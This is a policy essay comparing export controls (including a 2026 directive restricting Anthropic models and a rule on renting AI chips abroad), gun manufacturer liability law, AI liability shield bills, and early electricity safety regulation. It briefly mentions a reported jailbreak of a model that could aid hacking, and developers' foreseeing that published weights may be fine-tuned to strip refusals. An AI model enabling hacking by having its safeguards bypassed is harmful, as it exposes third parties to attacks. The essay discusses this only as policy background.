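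President George H. W. Bush announced catch-all controls for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons in December 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The government also restricts what Americans may do to help such weapons programmes. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) traces this restriction to a 1994 executive order on weapons proliferation.

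The American catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. A 2001 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744* mainly covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. The government has since added military uses in certain countries, foreign military intelligence, and some supercomputers and chip factories.

### What an exporter has to know

BIS's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires an exporter to get a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter has "knowledge" that a military-intelligence agency in China, Russia or certain other countries will use it. The regulations cover almost everything in the United States or made there, so this rule could apply to an office printer.

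According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the definition of "knowledge" has since 1996 included awareness that something is highly probable, not only certainty, and officials can infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard of the facts. An exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts can therefore still be treated as having knowledge.

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. Examples include a customer who refuses to explain what a product is for, gives a freight company as the final destination, or offers cash for something buyers normally finance. Another is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. The exporter must resolve any red flag before shipping. If there are no red flags, it can generally believe what the customer says, so the ordinary catch-all control does not require it to investigate every buyer.

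The government can also restrict exports to particular recipients. Since 1997 BIS has published the Entity List, which names foreign companies, universities and other organisations. Exporters often need a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to the regulations, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. It can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Under BIS's *Control Policy*, a company that gets such a notice about weapons uses must stop even goods already in transit.

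BIS had used these letters to control a type of product before it used them on AI models. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. The requirement applied regardless of what any particular customer planned to do with them. Less than two months later, BIS replaced the letter with a general rule on powerful chips.

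### The European version

Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers a shorter list of purposes. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority says the item may be intended for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU country without permission.

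An exporter that itself knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. In the United States, an exporter with that knowledge needs a licence without any further decision by the authorities. If a German pump maker learns that its customer is building missiles, it must report this to the German authorities and wait for their decision, while an American pump maker must apply for a licence or abandon the sale.

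Member states may also extend the duty to exporters who merely have grounds for suspicion. Article 5 contains a similar rule for unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations.

### Diversion and enforcement

Catch-all controls work best against companies with a lot to lose. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million for selling its products to a Chinese military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because of its supercomputers. The university bought through an alias, and some Cadence employees knew it. The case also shows that a buyer can use a false name to keep purchasing for years when a supplier's staff cooperate.

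Small intermediaries are harder to deter, and manufacturers often cannot tell who they sell to. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign components, of which only about 80 were subject to American export controls. The study shows how much of a modern weapon consists of parts that manufacturers sell through distributors to customers they never deal with directly. It does not measure how well the much stricter rules of 2022 work, because Russia had acquired many of the parts before those rules.

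The evidence on AI chips is less precise. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that the government does not know how well its controls work either. The center also noted that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

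Companies can also avoid the Entity List by creating subsidiaries. Before September 2025, an exporter could lawfully sell to an unlisted subsidiary, although the ownership was a red flag. BIS then extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. It suspended this rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was to return after 9 November 2026 unless the government extended the suspension.

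### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

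*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the letter to a researcher at Amazon who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that might let attackers use it for hacking. Amazon's chief executive told the government about the jailbreak. Anthropic responded that it also affected models that had been on sale for months.

Anthropic also said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not forbid it to serve. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

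A second letter on 26 June removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, but the department soon reversed the restriction on that model too, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

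The government relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in listed countries.

Mayer Brown doubts that either power applies. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The section on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including Canadian civilians. The government could reply that a Russian agent can open an account through Canada, but the same is true of nearly every online service, so that argument would leave the list of countries with little purpose.

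It is also unclear whether using a model on someone else's server involves an export. Customers sent questions to Fable 5 and received answers, but the model's weights stayed on Anthropic's computers. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology.

The best argument for the government starts from "deemed exports". When an American company shows controlled technical information to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Reddie suggests that the letter treated access to a model in the same way. But a customer who asks Fable 5 a question cannot use the answer to rebuild the model, so access differs from seeing the plans for a machine, which would let an engineer build it. A particular answer, such as working code for a cyberattack,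 might itself be controlled technology. That would be a stronger reason to restrict such answers than to restrict help with a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, so whether the department had the authority to issue the directive matters more here than whether the directive was wise.

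The directive used an end-use power, but the models' capabilities triggered it. The government did not need to find that any customer was a spy. Because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, a restriction on foreigners became a ban on everyone. A restriction based on who uses a product can be no more precise than the supplier's information about its users.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control describing the technical features that concern it. This would give developers fair notice, but it would explicitly be a model-level rule and would raise the same difficulties in choosing a threshold as SB 1047.

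*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that foreigners learned from the directive not to depend on American AI. It points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the timing shows only that the company saw a marketing opportunity. The paper's broader point is more convincing, because a foreign company that has lost a tool overnight has an obvious reason to want a copy it can keep.

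They also say that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories, so a ban on foreigners denies most engineers access to their own models. This overstates the effect, because export rules do not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. But the ban clearly interfered with Anthropic's work, and the second letter exempted its foreign employees.

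### Renting chips abroad

The other new control of 2026 concerns computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips but appeared free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably also went on to China.

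The government had begun to address this before November. A January 2026 rule allowed chip exports to China only if the buyer screened out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Under later guidance, the Commerce Department would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' operations abroad, but data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

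On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries.

The rule's new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

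The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each, to restricted companies without reaching the limit.

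Newer chips reach the limit sooner. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, or 223 B300s.

The limit is low compared with earlier thresholds. The rule that BIS abandoned in 2025 would have let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a licence. Running 16-bit operations at 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s would need roughly ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that would have brought a model under SB 1047, though they could still fine-tune large models or run them for many users. Section 744.24 therefore restricts who may rent a moderately large cluster, whatever they plan to use it for, rather than singling out the most powerful models.

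One exception, based on use, lets a data centre provide computing power without a licence if the power is used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to shoppers, and the arrangement is reported to BIS. It does not cover systems that generate new content.

BIS combined end-use controls with controls based on destination. The same rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the buyer plans to use them. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS apparently doubted that sellers could catch enough diversion by questioning buyers in countries where it thought the risk was high.

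### What the data centre must find out

If a data centre company in Finland wants to buy 2,000 H100s, the usual rules on red flags allow the seller to accept a plausible account of the company's business. Under section 744.24, however, the seller is expected to obtain details of the company's checks on its own customers and be able to show those details to BIS.

The Finnish company must therefore ask where each customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls it directly or indirectly. A German car maker passes these checks, but a games company in Dublin has a parent in Beijing, so its 500 chips count towards the limit.

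The company must also find out who its customers work for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted company or supply models to one. If a British laboratory uses 300 chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai, those chips count as well. The rule appears to add such customers' chips together, for a total of 800 H100s, or 12,665,600 units, so the seller needs a licence.

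Moving the British laboratory to a second site in Norway would not help if the two sites share work over a network, because BIS counts "linked data centers" as one. If the Finnish company cannot or will not answer the seller's questions, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The checks continue after delivery. If the German car maker leaves and the Dublin games company takes over its chips, the Finnish company may need a licence although no chip has moved. National Law Review (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain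 what happens if a data centre applies in time but receives no answer.

These checks should stop a company that openly belongs to a Chinese group. They will be less effective against a shell company with a nominee owner in Dublin, since the GAO used fictitious companies to get past checks on radioactive material. The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have never left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent an American cluster without triggering it.

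### Whether BIS has the authority

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the new rule.

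There is least doubt about the seller in the Finnish example, because it is exporting a physical chip and catch-all controls have always depended on what the buyer will do with the item. A data centre that already owns its chips is a harder case. BIS relies on the regulations' definition of a transfer within a foreign country, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user. Letting a new customer log in might be such a change, but treating it as one comes close to regulating a service, which BIS had said it did not do.

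BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres significant but contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice has a reasonable complaint, since BIS had left it on its website.

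At the start of December 2026 the rule was in force, and BIS was accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### A duty on suppliers

Export controls based on use place the main burden on suppliers. A foreign agent who wants Fable 5 to write an attack is mostly beyond the reach of American law, so Anthropic, the chip seller and the data centre have to find out about their customers and refuse some of them. In the terms of the AI debate, downstream use triggers the controls, but much of the duty falls upstream. A legislature that regulated AI uses in this way would therefore still impose duties on developers.

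Such a rule requires suppliers to know who their customers are. A chip seller can demand a list of tenants before it ships, but Anthropic did not know enough about the people behind its accounts to obey an order narrower than the one it effectively applied. It could collect proof of nationality from all its customers, but this would somewhat reduce their privacy, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be among those best able to forge the proof. Reddie also warns that this kind of regulation makes companies the gatekeepers of important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

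A developer that publishes a model's weights has no customers to check, and the general exemption for published software may keep a catch-all control from applying. A government would have to act before publication, when it can know what the model does but not who will use it.

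## Firearms manufacturers' immunity from lawsuits

Since 2005, US federal law has barred most lawsuits that seek to hold gun manufacturers liable for crimes other people commit with their products. Export controls, by contrast, require American companies to find out how foreign customers will use their goods. Legislators have more recently proposed liability shields for AI developers, though on different terms from the gun law.

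### The lawsuits that led to the act

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, four distributors and 12 gun shops. According to the Congressional Research Service, the city claimed that the industry was causing a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and that this raised costs for its police, fire department and public hospitals. New Orleans had already sued, and cities including Atlanta and Detroit brought similar cases. One aim of these suits was to reduce the flow of guns into illegal markets.

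Lawsuits against gun manufacturers rarely succeeded, though plaintiffs did better against gun shops. In 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn found several manufacturers negligent in how they distributed handguns, but New York's highest court then ruled that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care in distribution, and a federal appeals court threw out the verdict. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim in 2004. Levin and Lytton report in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* that, as of 2023, no plaintiff had won a judgment against a gun manufacturer over the criminal misuse of a weapon and kept it on appeal.

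A manufacturer has to pay lawyers even when it wins, and supporters of the industry feared that a single large verdict could destroy it. Opponents of immunity replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry. Since one city's suit could concern thousands of shootings, that count understates what the manufacturers stood to lose.

### What the act bars and allows

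Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. The law, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars suits against federally licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers, and against ammunition sellers and trade associations, over harm caused by the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, ammunition or a part for either. The ban applies to suits by governments as well as individuals, and to requests for court orders as well as money. The law also required courts to dismiss such suits already under way.

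The act has six exceptions. A suit can go ahead if:

- a court has convicted the defendant of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime, and that crime directly harmed the plaintiff
- a seller supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to use it dangerously, or broke a safety law in a way that counts as negligence in itself
- a manufacturer or seller knowingly violated a statute that applies to the sale or marketing of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to justify liability
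- the defendant broke a contract or warranty connected with the purchase
- a defect in design or manufacture caused the injury while someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way
- the US attorney general is enforcing federal gun laws.

The second exception mostly affects shops. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from a group that campaigns against gun violence, describes a mother who called a Missouri gun shop in 2012 and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court let the mother sue. In January 2026 a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee despite alleged signs of mental illness and intoxication. A manufacturer never meets the buyer, so it is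 much harder to show that the manufacturer ignored such signs.

The exception for defects does not cover injuries from a gun fired in a deliberate criminal act, because the law treats that crime as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. Someone shot in a robbery therefore cannot sue over the design of the robber's pistol, although an owner can sue if a pistol fires when he drops it.

The limit can apply even to unintentional shootings. In 2001 a 13-year-old boy in Illinois took his father's Beretta pistol, removed the magazine, wrongly believed that this had unloaded it, and killed his friend Joshua Adames. The family argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that stops the pistol from firing without its magazine. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the act barred the claim, because the boy had deliberately pulled the trigger and committed an offence by doing so. Without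 the act, a court could have asked whether Beretta should have foreseen this mistake, and might have held both the boy and the company responsible.

### Licences, serial numbers and product safety

The act left the industry's duties to the government in place. Anyone in the business of making or selling guns needs a federal licence. Manufacturers must put a serial number on each gun, which helps police trace it from a crime scene to the dealer who first sold it. Dealers must keep records and arrange a background check before selling to a member of the public, although federal law generally does not require this of private owners. Since 1986, federal law has also barred manufacturers from selling newly made machine guns to civilians, a rule based on what the weapon can do and not on the buyer's purpose.

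Few federal rules concern whether a gun is safe for its user. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it excluded firearms from the commission's authority. The commission can seek a recall of a hammer whose head flies off, but not of a pistol that fires when dropped. Lawsuits over defects are therefore more important for guns than for most consumer goods. The manufacturers' immunity is also unusual because no federal agency has checked that their designs are safe, whereas Monsanto won in *Durnell* because the EPA had approved its label.

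### Which laws open the door to a suit

Lawyers call the third exception the predicate exception because the plaintiff must first show an underlying (predicate) violation of a statute. A straightforward case involves "straw purchases", in which someone buys a gun for another person but claims it is for himself. In *Williams v. Beemiller*, a New York appeals court let a shooting victim sue a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer because he had alleged that they knowingly broke the federal law on sales records.

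Courts have found it harder to decide which general laws are "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. When New York City relied on the state's criminal nuisance law, the industry argued that only statutes specifically about guns counted, and the city argued that any law capable of covering gun sales did. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both readings and accepted laws that expressly regulate guns, that courts have applied to gun sales, or that clearly involve buying and selling guns. It found that the nuisance law did not qualify. The Ninth Circuit also rejected California's nuisance statutes, but an Indiana court let the city of Gary rely on Indiana's.

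*Soto v. Bushmaster* made the exception much more useful to plaintiffs. In 2012 a gunman used a Bushmaster rifle to murder 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Victims' families sued under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which covers businesses generally. They claimed that the company had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", and that the killer, who had dreamed of joining the army, chose it partly because of this marketing.

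In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let this claim proceed. It reasoned that states had traditionally used consumer-protection laws against dangerous advertising, and that Connecticut courts had already applied the state's own law to gun sales. It also noted that Congress had objected to liability for harm "solely caused by others", whereas the families blamed the company's own advertisements.

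In 2022 the families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million. Remington had gone bankrupt twice by then. Because the case never reached trial, the families didn't have to prove that the advertisements broke the law or influenced the killer, which would have been difficult.

### Mexico's claim against the manufacturers

In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor. Mexico has hardly any legal gun shops, and its government said that as many as 90 percent of the guns found at crime scenes there came from the United States. According to American data, the share was about two-thirds among guns traced between 2019 and 2024.

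Mexico argued that the manufacturers had committed a federal crime by aiding and abetting illegal gun sales, which could satisfy the predicate exception. It alleged that they supplied shops they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to supervise how shops sold guns, and designed products to attract drug cartels. Colt, for example, made a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

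The justices unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan explained that to aid and abet a crime, a company must do something to further it and want it to succeed. She contrasted two earlier cases. In the first, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, gave him discounts on his largest orders, and continued after the authorities warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld its conviction. In the second, victims of a terrorist attack sued Twitter and other companies because supporters of the Islamic State had used their platforms. The companies had treated those supporters like other users, and the victims lost.

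Kagan thought the gun manufacturers were more like Twitter. They sold to independent distributors, who supplied the shops, and Mexico had not identified any shop that a manufacturer knew was breaking the law. She considered a failure to supervise shops only "passive nonfeasance". She also reasoned that the Zapata pistol might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels.

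Most of this reasoning would apply to products other than guns. It would also protect an AI developer accused of aiding and abetting fraud merely because it knew that some customers were fraudsters. The 2005 act mattered because it forced Mexico to make the harder claim that the manufacturers had aided and abetted crimes. Without the act, Mexico could have tried to prove negligence, which does not require showing that a company wanted anyone to commit a crime.

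Companies that break the law can still face suits after the decision, as Giffords Law Center's *SCOTUS refuses to grant gun industry unfettered immunity* (2025) points out. The Court did not decide how close the link between a violation and the harm must be. Justice Clarence Thomas, in an opinion no other justice joined, suggested that plaintiffs might need an earlier finding of guilt or liability before they could use the exception, which would make it far less useful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's main failure was that it had not properly alleged any violation of a statute. In her view, Congress wanted elected legislatures to write the rules for guns and objected to lawsuits that would impose rules no legislature had passed.

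### State laws written for the exception

If Jackson is right, a state can restore plaintiffs' ability to sue by passing a suitable statute. Levin and Lytton had already argued that the act blocks claims based on judge-made law but leaves state legislatures free to regulate the industry and let victims sue.

New York passed such a statute in 2021. It requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from being sold or used unlawfully in the state, and forbids them from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. California and New Jersey adopted their own laws after the *Soto* decision. A company might therefore have a duty under state law to supervise its distributors, even if it had none under the law Kagan applied.

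The industry's trade association challenged New York's whole statute, arguing among other things that the federal act preempted it. The Second Circuit rejected the challenge in July 2025, reasoning that a conflict between federal law and some possible suits would not be enough to invalidate the whole statute. A manufacturer can therefore still argue that the act protects it in a particular case. On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. That refusal is not a ruling on the merits, and courts outside the Second Circuit remain free to disagree. In August 2023 the Third Circuit rejected the association's challenge to New Jersey's law as premature, without deciding whether the federal act preempted it.

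### Pistols that are easy to convert

Chicago sued the pistol manufacturer Glock under state law in March 2024, and New Jersey and Minnesota did the same that December. Criminals fit a small device, often called a switch, to Glock pistols to make them fire automatically. Federal law treats the switch as a machine gun, so an ordinary person who has one commits a crime. The three governments argue that Glock has long known how easily criminals can convert its pistols, could have made conversion harder, and chose not to.

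The exception for defects will rarely help plaintiffs, since shooting someone with a converted pistol is usually a crime. Chicago relies partly on a 2023 Illinois law similar to New York's. Glock can reply that it sells a lawful pistol and that whoever converts it commits a serious crime. Mexico had also complained about guns that were easy to convert. The manufacturers answered that, if Mexico were right, they had been selling machine guns for decades while prosecutors did nothing.

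The Supreme Court did not address that complaint separately, but it rejected a similar one about serial numbers that criminals can remove. It reasoned that federal law did not require anything better and that failing to improve a design did not amount to joining in a crime. That reasoning gives Glock only limited help, because Kagan also wrote that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the company has an "independent duty to act". A state law that requires reasonable precautions could create that duty, and a plaintiff who proved that Glock had violated the law would not have to show that Glock was an accomplice.

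Outside gun cases, courts disagree about when a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by changes that other people make to its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer had not sold a defective machine, even though it knew about the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger. Courts in many other states consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

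A warning can help a worker avoid injury, but it doesn't protect the victims of someone who wants to convert a pistol into a machine gun, so the suits against Glock depend on whether it could have sold a different design. The case for liability should be strongest when a dangerous change is easy and common, the manufacturer knows this, and another design would prevent it at little cost. A developer that publishes a model's weights can also foresee that someone will fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, but the developer may have no better design available.

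Without waiting for the courts, California passed a law in 2025 that bars dealers from selling certain easily converted pistols to anyone, starting in July 2026. Glock announced in October 2025 that it would discontinue many of its models and replace some of them. It described this as a commercial decision, and the new models alone do not prove that the old ones were defective.

### Ordinary causation or special treatment

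Supporters of the 2005 act say it restates the principle that the person who commits a crime is responsible for it. Congress found that the cities' theories had no foundation in "hundreds of years of the common law". In Mexico's case, the manufacturers compared themselves with the makers of kitchen knives, baseball bats and sports cars, who are not accomplices when a small percentage of customers commit crimes. The earlier suits partly support the act's defenders, because courts had rejected most claims against manufacturers before it passed.

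Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the bill, replied that under traditional principles a company may be liable for its own negligence "even if others are liable as well". Her account of the law is more accurate. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on a front door may have to compensate a tenant whom a burglar attacks, although the burglar is more to blame. The court considers whether the crime was foreseeable and what the landlord could have done to prevent it. The 2005 act usually prevents courts from considering those questions in lawsuits against gun manufacturers.

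A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. If that is right, the act did more than repeat existing law, though manufacturers may have benefited from lower legal costs and less uncertainty rather than from avoiding lawsuits they would have lost.

Feinstein overstated the case when she said that no other industry in America had such immunity. Since 1986, for example, people injured by childhood vaccines have generally had to seek compensation from a federal fund before suing the manufacturer, and they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. But they get access to the fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose, in exchange for the right they lose. Victims of gun crime got no such fund in 2005. Gun manufacturers had to hold a federal licence to qualify for immunity, but they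 already needed one to do business.

Congress also declined to make an exception to the immunity for a company's recklessness or gross negligence. Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment that would have let victims sue when either was a proximate cause of death or injury. Earlier versions of the bill included the amendment, but the final act did not.

### Liability shields for AI developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from civil liability for a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The gun law, by contrast, mainly protects manufacturers when criminals misuse a product that works.

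Suppose a hospital doctor relies on a model's summary of a patient's records, and the summary omits a drug allergy. Under Lummis's bill, the patient could not sue the developer for negligence if it had met the bill's conditions, but could still sue the doctor. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis says that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify a system's output, and denies that the bill provides blanket immunity.

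Unlike the gun law, the RISE Act would ask for quite a lot in return. Before releasing a product, the developer would have to publish:

- a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
- a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training.

The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures, and update all these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new fault. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused. The bill would not protect recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, a limit much like the one Congress left out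 of the gun law.

These conditions would make it easier for a hospital to choose a suitable model, but a developer could disclose that its summaries sometimes omit allergies, leave the fault in place through ordinary carelessness, and keep its immunity. A doctor would then bear the cost of mistakes that only the developer could correct. A hospital might refuse to buy the model, which would give the developer some reason to improve it. As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's legislative record, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no cosponsors for the bill and no progress since its introduction.

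Other proposals would have protected developers on different terms. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given them a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025, would have placed no conditions on developers. According to PYMNTS, it would have restricted state rules on the design of AI systems as well as on liability, whereas the RISE Act concerns only liability and attaches conditions.

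Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, is closer to the gun law because it covers catastrophic misuse. It would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability if the model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent similar disasters. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless would owe the victims nothing, and the victims would probably have little chance of collecting damages on that scale from the person who misused the model.

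## How electricity was made safe

Electricity companies are not liable for crimes that customers commit with their current, and they never needed a special law like the one that protects gun manufacturers. They must, however, supply the current at a safe voltage through properly built lines. Other rules cover appliances and the wiring in buildings, and insurers wrote many of them before any legislature did.

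In an article for CEPA, a think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson cites electricity as a precedent for not regulating AI as a technology. He writes that "steam, electricity, and computing were not regulated (though some applications were)", and that regulators waited until the dangers of specific applications became visible. Perault made a similar claim about computers. Electricity is a good test of these claims because few technologies have more uses.

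### Fires, overhead wires and the war of the currents

When Thomas Edison presented his light bulb in 1879, he claimed that electric lighting posed no fire danger. Nobody had written rules for installing it, and by 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills, according to *NEC History*.

The streets were dangerous too. A City University of New York history describes downtown Manhattan in the 1880s as a "forest of poles" whose wires regularly snapped in wind or ice. The arc lamps that lit the streets ran on thousands of volts. A telegraph wire was normally much safer, but it could kill if it touched an arc-light wire anywhere along its length.

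On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, grabbed such a wire, and thousands of people watched his body burn above the street. CUNY records that another lineman had died three days earlier. A coroner's report that year called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life", according to the NYC Municipal Archives. Mayor Hugh Grant then ordered the high-voltage arc lights off. The companies were also ordered to remove, repair and upgrade their wires, according to History News Network.

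Feeks died during the "war of the currents", a commercial fight between the sellers of two electrical systems. Edison sold direct current at about 110 volts, which was fairly safe but could not travel much more than a mile without heavy losses. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can raise or lower. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much energy in the same wire. Westinghouse could therefore send power to distant customers at high voltage and lower the voltage near their homes.

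Edison's side emphasized the danger. One of his assistants warned that "death lurks overhead" wherever an arc lamp burned, according to American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago*. Edison agreed with Grant that no insulation could make the wires safe, according to the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right*. Later that year, Edison wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely.

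Williamson uses this episode to show that competitors invent or exaggerate dangers. Edison had a commercial motive, and a ban on alternating current would have been an expensive mistake. But the coroner had no such motive, and the wires were killing people. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) describes Americans of the time as eager for electric light but afraid of its physical hazards, which seems a reasonable response. The city dealt with the danger by getting companies to bury or repair their wires, without banning either kind of current.

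### What the supplier must do

Electricity companies had to run their wires along public streets, so they needed the city's permission, called a franchise, and cities could attach conditions to it. States also intervened early. In 1884 New York State ordered companies in its largest cities to put their wires underground, although the companies resisted for years.

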